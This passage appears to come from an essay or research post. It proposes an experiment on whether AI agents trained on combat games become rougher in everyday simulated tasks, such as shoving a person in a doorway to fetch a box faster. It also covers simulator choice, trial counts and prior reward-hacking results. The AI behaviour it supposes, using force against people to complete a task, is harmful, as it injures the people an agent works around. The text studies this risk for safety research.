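The experiment would be fairly easy to design. One agent would train on a set of games that includes fighting. A second would train for the same number of hours with the fights replaced by something equally fast, such as racing or ball sports. A third would have no game training, because the British team's results suggest that further training can change a model's behaviour even when the content is harmless. For a policy like NitroGen, which cannot act before training, the third agent could train on robot data alone.

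The researchers would then put all three in a simulated home or workplace and give them everyday tasks they could finish faster by using force. A person might be standing in the doorway when the agent has to fetch a box, or a dog might be lying on the blanket it has to fold. Half the scenes should contain a reminder of a game, such as a sword-shaped tool. If the agent trained on combat were rougher only in those scenes, it would probably have carried over a habit, but if it were equally rough in all of them, it would more likely have learned a broader lesson.

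Genie 4 could supply lifelike scenes, and it allows up to about a minute of continuous interaction, which is long enough to see whether an agent shoves someone. But Google DeepMind says it still has trouble simulating several independent agents at once, and its guardrails might prevent it from showing an injury. A conventional simulator that records every collision would be a safer choice for the main measurements.

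The experiment would need many trials because attacks would probably be rare. Suppose the agent without combat training hits someone in 1% of trials and the agent with it does so in 3%. Researchers would need about 770 trials per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. If each trial lasts a minute, that is about 13 hours of simulated time per agent. They should also train several copies of each agent, since results varied a lot between runs in the experiments on reward hacking.
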